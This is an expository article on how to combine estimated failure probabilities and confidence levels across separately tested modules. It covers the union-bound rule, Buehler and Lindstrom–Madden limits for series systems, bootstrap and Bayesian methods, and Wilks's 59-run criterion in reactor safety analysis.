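# Combining Failure Probabilities and Confidence Levels When Module Guarantees Are Estimated from Data

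## Two numbers per module, and the basic rule for adding them

Many engineered systems consist of modules that different teams build and test separately. A driver-assistance system, for instance, may have a perception module that estimates the distance to the car ahead, a planning module that chooses a speed, and a control module that works the throttle and brakes. Engineers often certify such a system by testing each module and combining the results. One advantage is that they can reuse test results when a module changes. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) point out in *ScenicProver* that changing one module invalidates every earlier test of the assembled system, but if each module was tested separately, only the changed module needs new tests.

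Each module has a guarantee, a statement that is either true or false on any single use, such as "the distance estimate is within half a metre of the truth". The violation probability is the probability that the guarantee fails on a new use. This probability is unknown, so a tester runs the module many times and computes an upper bound on it, ε. The test runs are a random sample, and an unlucky sample can give a bound that is too low. A tested module therefore has a second number, the confidence level 1 − δ, which describes how often the testing procedure gives a correct bound.

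The number ε bounds the fraction of the module's future runs that end in violation, while δ bounds how often a test campaign would give a wrong value for that bound. If the same team repeated the whole campaign many times with fresh runs, it would compute a slightly different bound each time, and at least a fraction 1 − δ of those bounds would be correct. The combined statement, "with confidence 1 − δ over the test data, the violation probability is at most ε", is a two-layer guarantee, also known as a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) describes it as "a double layer of nested probabilities". Regulators can set the two numbers for different reasons, choosing ε by how much risk they tolerate and δ by how much doubt about the measurement they will accept.

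### The bound for a single module

Suppose a tester runs a module n times and counts x violations. The raw frequency x/n estimates the violation probability but does not bound it, and after a clean campaign it is zero, which no finite amount of testing can justify. The standard remedy comes from Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, who constructed limits for an unknown proportion that are correct in a specified percentage of repeated samples. In the one-sided version, ε is the largest violation probability at which a campaign would still have a chance of at least δ of showing x violations or fewer. It solves

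Σ C(n, j) εʲ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, x,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to place j violations among n runs. The left side is the binomial probability of x or fewer violations in n independent runs. Statistical software gives the answer directly, as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(x + 1, n − x) distribution.

To see why the bound is correct, let v be the true violation probability. The computed bound falls below v only if the observed count is so low that a module with violation probability v would produce that count, or a lower one, with probability less than δ. These counts form a lower tail with total probability less than δ, so the bound is wrong in less than a fraction δ of campaigns, whatever the value of v.

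When a campaign shows no violations the equation shrinks to (1 − ε)ⁿ = δ, which gives

ε = 1 − δ^(1/n).

This is slightly below ln(1/δ)/n, or about 3/n at 95% confidence. *Lower System Reliability Bounds from Binary Failure Data Using Bootstrapping* (Leemis, 2006) gives the bound in terms of reliability, which is one minus the violation probability. A component that passes all 100 tests has a lower reliability bound of 0.970 at 95% confidence, so ε is 3.0%. A component that passes all 10 tests has a bound of only 0.741. With 97 passes in 100 tests the bound is 0.924, so the three failures raise ε from 3.0% to 7.6%.

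Simpler formulas do much worse than the exact one when violations are rare. Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that many papers use for convenience, gives x/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For a thousand clean runs at 95% confidence, this is 3.9%, against 0.30% from the exact formula. The interval given by the mean plus or minus two standard deviations can instead be too narrow. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) shows that it has zero width after a clean test, however small the test was.

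The exact bound also has some slack, because violation counts are whole numbers. With a thousand runs, as before, the lowest value the bound can take is 0.299%, which occurs when every run is clean. So if the true violation probability is 0.29%, the bound is correct in every possible campaign. If it is 0.30%, the bound is wrong whenever a campaign is clean, which happens just under 5% of the time. The actual confidence therefore equals the stated confidence for some values of v and exceeds it for others.

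These guarantees require the runs to be independent draws from the conditions of future use, which the data cannot verify. Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in his account, so testers have to arrange for it. In *CORE-RL*, a procedure for certifying control policies that a vendor delivers as a black box, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) sample a new starting state and new noise for every episode and reset the simulator in between. They also count both missed goals and safety breaches as failures, since a policy that ends every episode early would otherwise look perfectly safe. Testers must also keep test data separate from training data, which means designers cannot learn from the runs used for testing, a trade-off that Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025) describe in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*. The number of runs should be fixed in advance, because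 δ no longer describes the error rate if a team keeps testing until the results look good.

### The basic rule and its proof

Suppose a system has k modules, and its guarantee holds on every use in which all the module guarantees hold. Module i has an unknown violation probability vᵢ, and its tests support the bound vᵢ ≤ εᵢ with confidence 1 − δᵢ. Then, with confidence at least 1 − Σδᵢ, the system's violation probability is at most Σεᵢ. This two-layer guarantee for the whole system is the system claim. In *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, Calafiore (2026) calls the rule a "modular calibration rule" and remarks that it is elementary.

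The proof twice applies the union bound, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities.

On any fresh use, the system can violate its guarantee only if at least one module violates its own. With the test data held fixed, the system's violation probability over uses is therefore at most v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ, where each vᵢ is module i's true violation probability, not an estimate.

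Across test campaigns, each bound εᵢ is wrong with probability at most δᵢ, so the probability that at least one of the k bounds is wrong is at most δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₖ. In all other campaigns every bound is correct, so Σvᵢ ≤ Σεᵢ and the claim follows.

Neither step requires independence, which is the rule's main strength in practice. Violations on a given use may coincide, for example when fog blinds the camera on the same trips on which a wet road lengthens the braking distance. The union bound over uses allows for this. The team may also have evaluated all three modules on the same recorded trips, so an unrepresentative set of trips can invalidate all three bounds at once. The union bound over campaigns allows for that. Vin and colleagues also add the violation probabilities but multiply the confidence levels, which gives a slightly higher overall confidence but requires the pieces of evidence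 to be independent.

The sum of the εᵢ is the best possible bound without knowing how the violations overlap. The system's violation probability equals the sum of the modules' violation probabilities if the modules never fail on the same use, but only the largest of them if the modules always fail together, in which case the sum can be up to k times too high. This overlap is the first source of looseness, the gap between the certified bound and the actual violation probability.

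The rule requires showing that the module guarantees together imply the system's guarantee. Vin and colleagues let engineers supply a machine-checked proof of that step. The violation probabilities must also refer to the same uses. For example, if a team tested a planner on perfect distance readings, the planner's bound is for perfect readings, but inside the system it will receive whatever the perception module produces.

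### Three modules with a thousand clean runs each

Suppose the perception, planning and control modules each complete 1,000 independent runs without a violation. At 95% confidence per module, the bound on each module's failure probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or 0.299%. Adding the three bounds gives a system bound of 0.90%, and adding the three 5% chances of error leaves 85% confidence. To reach 95% confidence for the system, the engineer can allow each module a third of the 5% chance of error, which raises the module bounds to 0.409% and the system bound to 1.23%. With 99.9% confidence per module, the system bound is 2.07% at 99.7% confidence.

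| Confidence per module | Bound per module | System bound | System confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.299% | 0.90% | at least 85% |
| 98.33% | 0.409% | 1.23% | at least 95% |
| 99.9% | 0.688% | 2.07% | at least 99.7% |

All three rows describe the same 3,000 runs, and each is a valid claim. The engineer should pick one before the campaign starts, because a confidence level chosen afterward to make the results look better no longer holds. From the first row to the last, the chance of a wrong claim falls by a factor of 50, from 15% to 0.3%, while the bound on the violation probability grows by a factor of 2.3.

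Even one violation in the perception module's thousand runs would have raised its bound at 95% confidence to about 0.47%, and the figure in the first row from 0.90% to 1.07%.

Even if the engineer could establish independence, it would hardly tighten the bound at this step. Calafiore's product version of the rule, which requires independence both across modules and across their test data, changes the first row from 0.897% at 85% confidence to 0.895% at 85.7%. Much more of the looseness comes from adding three worst cases that would rarely occur together. Methods for series systems remove a good part of it using the same data, as the next section explains.

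### Why a small ε costs more than a small δ

The calculation can also run backwards, from the claim an engineer needs to the tests that would support it. Let the target be a system violation probability of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. These totals are the risk budget and the confidence budget. The simplest way to share them, known as Bonferroni splitting, gives every module ε/k and δ/k. With clean campaigns, each module needs enough runs that

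(1 − ε/k)ⁿ ≤ δ/k.

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that −ln(1 − ε/k) is almost exactly ε/k when ε/k is small, gives

n ≈ (k/ε) · ln(k/δ).

The number of modules appears twice, as a factor and inside a logarithm. The exact numbers for a target of 1% at 95% confidence are as follows.

| Modules | Clean runs per module | Factor from splitting ε | Factor from splitting δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 1 | 1 |
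| 3 | 1,227 | 3 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 5,296 | 10 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 76,006 | 100 | 2.54 |

Testing reduces δ much faster than it reduces ε. Each additional clean run multiplies the chance that a module with failure probability ε passes every test by 1 − ε, so δ falls exponentially. At ε = 1%, about 230 additional clean runs make δ ten times smaller. At the same δ, ε shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, so making it ten times smaller takes ten times as many runs. Learning theorists routinely rely on the fast decrease in δ. According to *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026), controlling the failure of many statements at once typically adds only a logarithmic term. The union bound offers no similar remedy for ε, because the violations of separate modules can add up.

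Very small targets are therefore impractical to certify by testing alone. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that certifying a failure probability of one in a billion at 95% confidence takes roughly three billion clean runs. If that target is split over ten modules, each needs about 53 billion. The paper's solution is to prove the program correct on all but a small region of inputs and sample only inside that region.

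The table also shows that modular testing can need far more runs than end-to-end testing. If each run exercises only one module, ten modules need 52,960 runs in total, whereas 299 clean runs of the assembled system would support the same claim. Modular testing is therefore worthwhile only if modules are reused, if they take few resources to run in isolation, or if proofs make testing some of them unnecessary.

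The confidence budget need not be split equally. When no failures are observed, the system bound is close to Σ ln(1/δᵢ)/nᵢ. For a fixed budget, this sum is smallest when each δᵢ is proportional to 1/nᵢ, which gives the largest share to the module with the fewest runs. If the control module had only 100 runs and the other two still had 1,000, an equal split would give a system bound of 4.83% at 95% confidence, and the better split would give 4.22%. The gain is modest because the bound depends only logarithmically on each δᵢ. The engineer must fix the shares before seeing any results.

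### Guarantees that come with one number

Some modules come with a guarantee from conformal prediction, a method that ranks a model's errors on a held-out calibration set and uses the ranking to build prediction sets, such as an interval around a distance estimate, that contain the truth at a chosen rate. This guarantee is usually marginal, meaning that the rate is an average over both the calibration data and the new case, so there is one number and no separate confidence level. A team that calibrates once and then deploys needs a guarantee for the threshold it actually has. With 99 calibration errors and the threshold set at the largest, the average violation probability is 1%, but about one calibration in twenty gives a threshold whose violation probability exceeds 3%, by an order-statistic law that a later section sets out. The same data therefore give a marginal guarantee of 1% and a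 two-layer guarantee of 3% at 95% confidence. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) uses the two-layer form because the cruise controller runs on one fixed calibration set, and this requires a stricter threshold. Marginal guarantees can also be added across modules with only the union bound over uses, but the sum is an average over calibrations that the team did not perform.

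Conformal prediction also has a two-layer version, and its resemblance to the Clopper–Pearson bound has misled people. Coppola and Mazo criticise three safety-verification papers from 2024 that used it to bound a failure probability from yes-or-no outcomes. Their counterexample needs only two calibration runs. At suitable settings, the method predicts "no violation" unless both runs ended in violation, in which case it returns both possible outcomes, a prediction that cannot be wrong. If the module's true violation probability is above the target, the method keeps its promised confidence only because of these uninformative predictions. In that case, an engineer who saw one clean run and one violation, received the prediction "no violation", and concluded that the violation probability was below the target would be wrong. For pass-or-fail data, the binomial bound is the right tool.

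### Two misreadings

A common mistake is to add the module bounds but keep the confidence level of a single module. In the running example, that means reporting 0.90% at 95% confidence, when the basic rule gives only 85%. Sharper methods can sometimes justify 95%, but adding the bounds does not. To claim 0.90% at 95% by the basic rule, an engineer needs 1,363 clean runs per module instead of 1,000. The error grows with the number of modules. With twenty modules at 95% each, the basic rule leaves no confidence, since 20 × 5% is 100%, and even if the test campaigns were fully independent, all twenty bounds would be correct only 36% of the time.

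The other misreading is that 1 − δ is the probability that the system is safe. Once a campaign is over, its bound is either right or wrong. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that the 95% in a 95% confidence interval refers only to how often such intervals would contain the true value over very many studies, and only if all the assumptions behind them were correct. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces the error to confusing what is known before the data arrive with what is known afterwards.

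The share of certified modules that meet their limit can be far below the confidence level. Suppose a supplier has 1,000 modules and the limit on violation probability is 1%. Of these, 990 have a violation probability of 1.1% and the other ten have 0.01%. The supplier tests each module in 299 runs and certifies those with no violations as "at most 1%, with 95% confidence". About 36 of the poor modules pass by luck, along with nearly all of the good ones, so almost four in five of the roughly 46 certified modules exceed the limit. The confidence statement is still valid, because a poor module's bound is wrong in only 3.7% of campaigns, within the 5% allowance. Calculating the probability that a particular certified module meets the limit also requires a prior distribution, which is an assumption about how common good modules were before testing. The Clopper–Pearson bound does not use one.

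*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, finds that misunderstandings of confidence intervals are common in every population studied, including people with long experience and substantial education.

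## Component tests for a system that fails if any part fails

In reliability engineering, a series system is one that fails whenever any one of its parts fails. A driver-assistance system is a series system if a violation in its perception, planning or control module can make the whole system fail. With 1,000 clean runs of each module, the basic rule gave a system bound of 1.23% at 95% confidence. Methods designed for series systems give about 0.30% from the same 3,000 runs.

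These methods go back to *Confidence Intervals for the Product of Two Binomial Parameters* (Buehler, 1957), which solved the problem for two components. Much of the later work came from aerospace and weapons programmes, where full-scale tests are few and expensive. Saunders wrote *On Confidence Limits for the Performance of a System When Few Failures* (1967) with Boeing's Saturn 1-C in mind. *Point and Interval Estimation of Series System Reliability Using Small Data Sets* (Willits, 1994) studied a bomber, its missile and its warhead. The US Air Force expected fewer than ten test results on some newly fielded weapons.

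### Why separate limits waste information

A team that gives each module its own limit claims that the violation probabilities of the perception, planning and control modules are all at most 0.409%. If these three unknown probabilities are the coordinates of a point, the team is claiming that the point lies in a cube with sides of 0.409%. The system bound of 1.23% comes from the far corner of that cube, where each module's violation probability is as high as its own tests allow.

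A module with a violation probability of 0.409% completes 1,000 runs without a violation about one time in 60. If the test samples are independent, all three modules in a system with that violation probability per module would do so about one time in 216,000. A 95% confidence bound only needs to exclude systems that would do this well less than one time in 20.

The cube also describes more than the engineer needs, because the system claim concerns only the violation probability of the whole system, not how much each module contributes to it. Willits notes that multiplying the component limits gives a valid confidence interval for the system, but not the shortest one.

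### Buehler's construction

Buehler's idea was to put the confidence statement directly on the system. It has three steps.

1. Before testing, rank every possible outcome of the whole test programme from best to worst. An outcome is a list of violation counts, one for each module. A common ranking uses the estimated system reliability, which is the product of the modules' pass rates.
2. After testing, take each combination of module violation probabilities that the system might have. For each one, compute the probability that the programme would give the observed outcome or a better-ranked one.
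3. Keep the combinations for which this probability is at least δ. The bound is the largest system violation probability among them.

With one module, the only sensible ranking is by the number of violations, and the result is the Clopper–Pearson bound.

The proof of coverage is also much the same as for one module. If step 3 keeps the system's true combination of violation probabilities, the reported bound is at least as large as the true system value, and so is correct. Step 3 rejects the true combination only if the observed outcome ranks so high that the true system would produce one ranked at least as high with probability less than δ. The outcomes that lead to rejection make up the top of the ranking and have total probability less than δ, so the bound is wrong in less than a fraction δ of campaigns.

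No other method that uses the same ranking can give a smaller bound at the same confidence level, provided it never reports a larger bound for a better outcome. Suppose another method reported a smaller bound for some outcome. Then some possible system would have a violation probability above that bound and more than a δ chance of producing this outcome or a better one. The method's bound would be too low for that system after every one of those outcomes, so the method would not achieve its stated confidence level. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) proves both properties for a general model, which may include unknown dependence between components.

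### The running example, from 1.23% to 0.30%

Three clean campaigns are the best possible result under any sensible ranking, so "this outcome or a better one" means just this outcome. With violation probabilities v₁, v₂ and v₃ and independent test samples, its probability is

[(1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)(1 − v₃)]¹⁰⁰⁰.

Suppose first that the modules also fail independently of one another in operation. The expression in square brackets is then exactly the system's reliability. Requiring the whole expression to be at least 0.05 means that the system's violation probability is at most

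1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.299%.

This equals the bound for a single module with 1,000 clean runs, because the engineer can group the first run of each module, then the second run of each, and so on. The 3,000 module runs then make 1,000 imaginary system runs, none of which contains a violation.

Modules may not fail independently on the road, however, and the component tests contain no information about how their violations overlap. In the worst case the system's violation probability is the full sum v₁ + v₂ + v₃. The bound is then the largest value of this sum for which the probability of three clean campaigns is still at least 0.05. For a fixed product of pass probabilities, the sum of the violation probabilities is largest when all three are equal, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Each module then has a violation probability of 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or 0.0998%, and the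 bound is

3 × [1 − 0.05^(1/3000)] = 0.2994%.

Allowing for any dependence in operation therefore raises the bound from 0.2991% to 0.2994%. The difference is small because independent modules that each fail once in a thousand uses would hardly ever fail together, so assuming independence subtracts almost nothing from the sum of their failure probabilities.

For three modules, Buehler's construction improves on the basic rule by a factor of 4.1 because it avoids splitting ε and δ. This is the product of the two factors in the earlier table, 3 for splitting ε and 1.37 for splitting δ. With n clean runs for each of k modules, the basic rule gives a system bound of about (k/n) · ln(k/δ), while Buehler's limit is about (1/n) · ln(1/δ), which does not depend on k. For ten modules with 1,000 clean runs each, the basic rule gives 5.28% and Buehler's limit is 0.30%.

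The same holds for the number of tests. To certify a system failure probability of at most 1% at 95% confidence with three modules, the basic rule needs 1,227 failure-free runs of each module. Buehler's limit needs 300, even with arbitrary dependence in operation, and never needs more than 300 per module however many modules there are. The total still grows with the number of modules, so end-to-end testing needs fewer runs overall.

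When the sample sizes differ, the module with the fewest tests determines the clean-campaign bound. In Li's example, two components pass all six and all eight of their tests, respectively, and the confidence level is 90%. Separate limits, each at 95%, give a system reliability of at least 0.417, while Buehler's limit is 0.1^(1/6), or 0.681. The worst case puts all the unreliability in the component with six tests, so the other component's two extra tests don't raise Buehler's limit. In the earlier variant of the running example, the control module had only 100 clean runs. Buehler's limit on the failure probability is then 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%, with or without dependence in operation. The basic rule gives 4.22% with the best split of δ.

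### The Lindstrom–Madden approximation

Once violations occur, the formula no longer has such a simple form, and the engineer has to search through combinations of violation probabilities for the worst one. Lindstrom and Madden proposed a shortcut that needs only the single-module formula. It treats the component data as if they came from one test of the whole system. Let module i have nᵢ runs and xᵢ violations. The number of imaginary system runs is the smallest of the sample sizes,

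N = min(n₁, …, n_k),

and the number of imaginary violations is N times the estimated system violation probability,

X = N · [1 − (1 − x₁/n₁) · … · (1 − x_k/n_k)].

The bound is the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(X + 1, N − X) distribution, as for a single module. X does not have to be a whole number, because the beta distribution is also defined for fractional parameters.

Suppose tests of 1,000 runs per module find 2 violations in perception, 0 in planning and 1 in control. The estimated system reliability is 0.998 × 1 × 0.999, or 0.997002, so X is 2.998 and the Lindstrom–Madden bound for the whole system at 95% confidence is 0.773%. The basic rule with an equal split of δ gives 0.773% for perception alone, 0.409% for planning and 0.603% for control, or 1.78% in total.

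*Bounds for Optimal Confidence Limits for Series Systems* (Harris and Soms, 1980) proves that, for several common rankings, including the product of pass rates, the Lindstrom–Madden bound is never more optimistic than Buehler's limit. The two agree exactly when X is a whole number. Otherwise, rounding X down gives a bound that is never less optimistic than Buehler's limit. In the running example, Buehler's limit must therefore lie between 0.628%, the bound for two violations in 1,000 runs, and 0.773%, the Lindstrom–Madden bound. A direct search for the worst case gives 0.76%, to two decimals, whether or not the modules fail independently in operation.

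| Test results for the three modules | Basic rule, equal split | Lindstrom–Madden | Buehler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs each, no violations | 1.23% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 1,000 runs each, with 2, 0 and 1 violations | 1.78% | 0.77% | 0.76% |
| 1,000, 1,000 and 100 runs, no violations | 4.83% | 2.95% | 2.95% |

Every entry holds at 95% confidence. The gain is largest when no campaign has a failure, which is when the basic rule allows for the least plausible combination of modules.

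With very small samples the shortcut is a little looser. In one of Harris and Soms's examples, three subsystems are tested 10, 12 and 30 times. The second fails three times and the others never fail. At 90% confidence the Lindstrom–Madden limit on system reliability is 0.500, and they show that Buehler's limit is at most 0.525. Multiplying separate limits, each with a third of the 10% error allowance, gives only 0.28. Willits cites simulations by Martz and Duran in which the shortcut was far too conservative in some circumstances, but he concludes that it is the only approximation he reviews that can legitimately be used with small samples.

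### What the method costs

The method multiplies the probabilities of the three clean campaigns, which is valid only if the test samples are independent. Modules evaluated on the same recorded trips do not meet this condition. Buehler's construction can also handle dependent samples. If v₁ + v₂ + v₃ is greater than 0.897%, at least one module has a violation probability above 0.299%, and that module has less than a 5% chance of a clean campaign. The chance that all three campaigns are clean is therefore also less than 5%, whatever the dependence between them. Three clean campaigns thus support a bound of 0.90% at 95% confidence without assuming independence. The basic rule gives the same bound only 85% confidence, because it also has to cover three separate claims about the modules. However, the engineer loses two thirds of the improvement in ε that independent samples would give. If the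 modules ran together as one system, the engineer can avoid this loss by counting joint events in whole-system runs, as reactor analysts do.

The ranking also has to be fixed before the tests, because the coverage proof requires the outcomes for which the bound is wrong to form the top of a single list. An engineer who sees 2, 0 and 1 violations could then choose a ranking that puts above this result only those outcomes in which no module did worse. This gives a limit of 0.70% instead of 0.76%. The lower limit would be valid if the engineer had chosen that ranking in advance, but the limits for other outcomes would then have been less favourable. If the engineer picks the most favourable ranking after each campaign, the limits no longer have the stated confidence.

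Even when the ranking is fixed in advance, the confidence interval can become longer as the estimated reliability rises, as *A comment on Buehler optimal confidence bounds for series systems reliability* (1991) shows with examples. The coverage is still correct, but a manager may find it hard to accept that better-looking data led to a weaker guarantee. The optimality result does not rule this out, because it compares only methods that share a ranking.

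Computation has been the main obstacle. Willits could solve the optimisation with standard software for fewer than three components and moderate samples, but found no general algorithm he could implement for four or more. *Transform-Resampled Double Bootstrap Percentile with Applications in System Reliability Assessment* (2025) still describes the method as limited to pass-or-fail components and simple structures. This limitation is computational, since Li's theorem also covers lifetime data and other system structures. Li's numerical tests, however, include no more than two components.

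An approximate computation is dangerous because it reports too high a reliability. The search looks for the worst system that the data allow, and if it stops early, it has not found that system. Li illustrates this with the two components that passed six and eight tests. If both had reliability 0.85, they would pass all fourteen tests with probability 0.103. This is above the 10% threshold, so the data allow this system, whose reliability is 0.7225. A search that stopped there would report 0.7225 instead of the correct limit, 0.681. If the true reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, the system's is 0.72. All fourteen tests then succeed in 11.3% of campaigns, and each time the reported limit is higher than the true reliability, so the method is wrong more often than the permitted 10%. Li's remedy divides the space of possible systems into regions and discards a region only after proving that no system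 in it can lower the limit. The lowest value still possible in the remaining regions is safe to report at any time.

None of this affects campaigns with no violations, for which the formulas above are exact. When there are violations, the Lindstrom–Madden bound is conservative under Harris and Soms's conditions, and an engineer can compute it in a spreadsheet.

### The bootstrap and the component that never failed

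Simulation is an easier way to get a lower confidence limit for the system. The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of a result by resampling the data. For each component in a series system, the computer draws a simulated test campaign of the same size, using the observed pass rate as the true one. It multiplies the simulated pass rates to get a simulated system reliability and repeats this, say, 10,000 times. The 95% limit is the value that only 5% of the simulated reliabilities fall below. Leemis applies this to three components that passed 21 of 23, 27 of 28 and 82 of 84 tests. The estimated system reliability is 0.860, and the 95% bootstrap limit is 0.746.

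The procedure does not work when a component has passed every test. Its observed pass rate is 1, so it also passes every test in every simulated campaign, and the simulation shows no uncertainty about that component. Leemis points out that the bootstrap then treats two passes in two tests the same as 100 in 100. In the running example, every simulated campaign of every module would be without a violation, so the bound on the system's violation probability would be zero at any confidence level.

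Engineers had met the same difficulty decades earlier. Saunders noted that the usual large-sample formula takes no account of a component that never failed, however long it was tested. He wrote that a request for more test data was "sometimes nothing but a covert wish for more failures". The Air Force command in Willits's study was using a formula that could not be computed if no component had failed, which often happens when reliable parts are tested ten times or fewer.

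When a component has passed every test, Leemis gives its reliability a prior distribution. He uses a beta distribution because combining it with pass-or-fail data gives another beta distribution. The simulation then draws the component's reliability from this updated distribution instead of setting it to 1. If the second component in his example had passed all 28 tests instead of 27, the estimated system reliability would rise by 0.032. With a uniform prior, which treats every reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the system's limit rises by only 0.002, from 0.746 to 0.748. Leemis considers this unacceptable and tries other priors, which give limits between 0.725 and 0.785 for the same data. The lowest of these limits is below the 0.746 found when the component failed once.

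Leemis also simulated systems of three components to check how often nine versions of the procedure gave a correct limit, with a target of 95%. For component reliabilities up to 0.8, all nine were close to the target. At 0.99, three were correct only 73% to 75% of the time, and the other six were correct every time, so their limits were lower than necessary. For a single component with 23 tests, no one prior gave the right coverage for all reliabilities from 0.91 to 0.99. Leemis recommends asking an expert to estimate each component's reliability, then searching for a prior that gives correct coverage near that value. The coverage then depends on the expert's estimate, especially for highly reliable components, whose tests usually show no failures.

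### Bayesian limits and the weight of the prior

A fully Bayesian analysis gives every module a prior, whether or not it has failed. It updates each prior with the module's test results, combines the updated distributions into one for the system, and finds the value that the system's violation probability is below with 95% probability. This is a probability statement about the particular system the team tested, which a confidence level cannot provide. The analysis needs no special treatment for test campaigns without failures, and simulation makes it easy to compute for any number of modules.

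The objection is that with clean data the prior can largely determine the result. In the running example, a uniform prior on each module's violation probability gives a system limit of 0.63%. The Beta(½, ½) prior, another common choice for an analyst who wants to assume little, gives 0.39%. A Beta(⅓, 1) prior, which puts more weight near zero, gives 0.30%, about the same as Buehler's limit. All three limits use the same 3,000 clean runs, which give no basis for choosing between the priors.

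The choice of prior matters more as the number of modules grows. With ten modules and 1,000 clean runs each, uniform priors give an upper limit of 1.57% on the system's failure probability, about five times Buehler's limit. Although a uniform prior may look neutral for one module, using it for ten independent modules amounts to expecting, before any test, that the system will fail on 99.9% of its uses. To be neutral about the system, an analyst would need to change the prior on each module whenever the number of modules changed.

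*Maximum Likelihood Reliability Estimation from Subsystem and Full-System Tests* (Maranzano and Spall, 2022) estimates the reliability of an aircraft and its missile from test data alone. It compares the result with an earlier Bayesian analysis and finds that the prior information significantly influenced the system estimate. The paper also raises a concern about every method based on component tests, including Buehler's. The model that links the components to the system may be wrong, for instance because it omits a component, and more component tests do not remove that error. The paper therefore recommends including some tests of the full system.

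Willits tested how accurate priors need to be by simulating 32 series systems of five or ten components, with four or ten tests per component and 5,000 data sets per system. The Bayesian estimate of system reliability had a larger average error than the product of the components' pass rates in all 16 systems with inaccurate priors, and a smaller one in nine of the 16 with accurate priors. For limits on system reliability, he recommends a Bayesian method if there is high confidence that each component's prior mean is within 20 percent of its true reliability, and the Lindstrom–Madden bound otherwise. A prior mean of 0.80 would meet that condition for a component with a true reliability of 0.99, although it implies twenty times as many failures.

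## Reactor safety calculations with several limits at once

Analysts who license nuclear reactors also have to allow for several kinds of failure, but they have an advantage over a team that tests modules separately. Each run of their computer model produces every quantity that has a limit, so they can check whether any limit was violated in that run.

A standard example is the loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and the fuel heats up until emergency cooling takes effect. US rules limit the peak temperature of the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, to 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). They also limit the cladding's oxidation at its worst point and its total oxidation across the core, which indicates how much hydrogen forms. Analysts can't repeat such an accident in a real plant, so they simulate the flow of water, steam and heat with a program called a thermal-hydraulic code.

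### The 95/95 criterion

The US rule of 1974 required deliberately pessimistic models and inputs. In the late 1980s the regulator also began to accept realistic models, if the analyst showed "with a high level of probability" that the limits would be met. *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book published by Spain's nuclear regulator, describes what followed. A 1989 regulatory guide set the probability at 95% but barely mentioned the uncertainty from running the code a limited number of times. The German company GRS then developed a method that added 95% confidence, and regulators began to require both numbers.

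The resulting 95/95 criterion is a two-layer guarantee with ε = 5% and δ = 5%. With 95% confidence over the random runs, at least 95% of outcomes must stay within the limit. Kloos and Pointner (2016), in *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion*, list France, Germany, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Korea and the US among the countries where analysts simulate accidents with random inputs and evaluate the results statistically.

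Analysts give each uncertain input, such as a parameter in a heat-transfer model or the state of the plant when the pipe breaks, a probability distribution, often based on expert judgement. For every run, the computer draws a new value of each input from these distributions. The violation probability is therefore the share of simulated accidents that exceed a limit, given that an accident of this kind happens. Analysts search for the break size and location with the worst consequences and use those in every run instead of drawing them at random.

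### Wilks's formula and the 59 runs

In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks showed that the largest value in a random sample can serve as an upper limit for most of the population it came from. He was working on a problem in manufacturing quality control.

Let γ be the share of outcomes that the limit should cover, here 95%, and let Q be the unknown temperature that a share γ of all simulated accidents stay below. A single run stays below Q with probability γ, so N independent runs all stay below Q with probability γᴺ. Only then is the largest temperature in the sample too low. In every other case at least one run has reached Q, and the largest temperature covers at least a share γ of outcomes. The confidence is therefore

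β = 1 − γᴺ.

For γ = 0.95, 58 runs give a confidence of 94.9% and 59 runs give 95.2%, so the criterion requires 59. This number does not depend on the shape of the temperature distribution, which is unknown, or on the number of uncertain inputs.

Writing γ as 1 − ε and β as 1 − δ gives (1 − ε)ᴺ = δ, the equation for a module that passes every test. Both methods use this equation, but Clopper and Pearson start from a limit and bound the probability of exceeding it, while Wilks starts from a probability and finds a limit. The largest of 59 temperatures is below 2,200 °F exactly when none of the 59 runs violates that limit.

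With more runs, an analyst can discard the most extreme results and still have a 95/95 limit, such as the second-largest value of 93 runs, the third-largest of 124, or the fourth-largest of 153.

### Why separate limits do not hold jointly

Suppose an analyst takes the largest value of each of the three quantities from the same 59 runs. Each is a valid 95/95 limit on its own. But the three 5% allowances can add up, as in the basic rule, so up to 15% of accidents may exceed at least one limit even if all three limits are correct. If the extreme values of the three quantities come from different accidents, the confidence that the three limits together cover 95% of outcomes also falls, to 57%, compared with 80% for two quantities.

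Pál and Makai (2002), in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, warned that testing outputs separately could lead to false safety decisions. Their later paper, *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* (2005), gives an example with 100 simulated runs and two weakly correlated outputs. Each output broke its limit in two runs, and four runs broke at least one limit. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the probability of a violation is 6.2% for each output alone and 8.9% for at least one of the two limits. They concluded that the single-output figure "should not be used in safety analysis".

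Pál and Makai argue that separate tests fail because the outputs are dependent, and would allow them if the outputs were independent. That exception is a mistake, because two independent outputs that each exceed their limits in 5% of runs will produce at least one violation in 9.75% of runs. Dependence determines how often the violations occur in the same run, but separate 95% limits do not give a joint 95% limit unless the violations always occur together.

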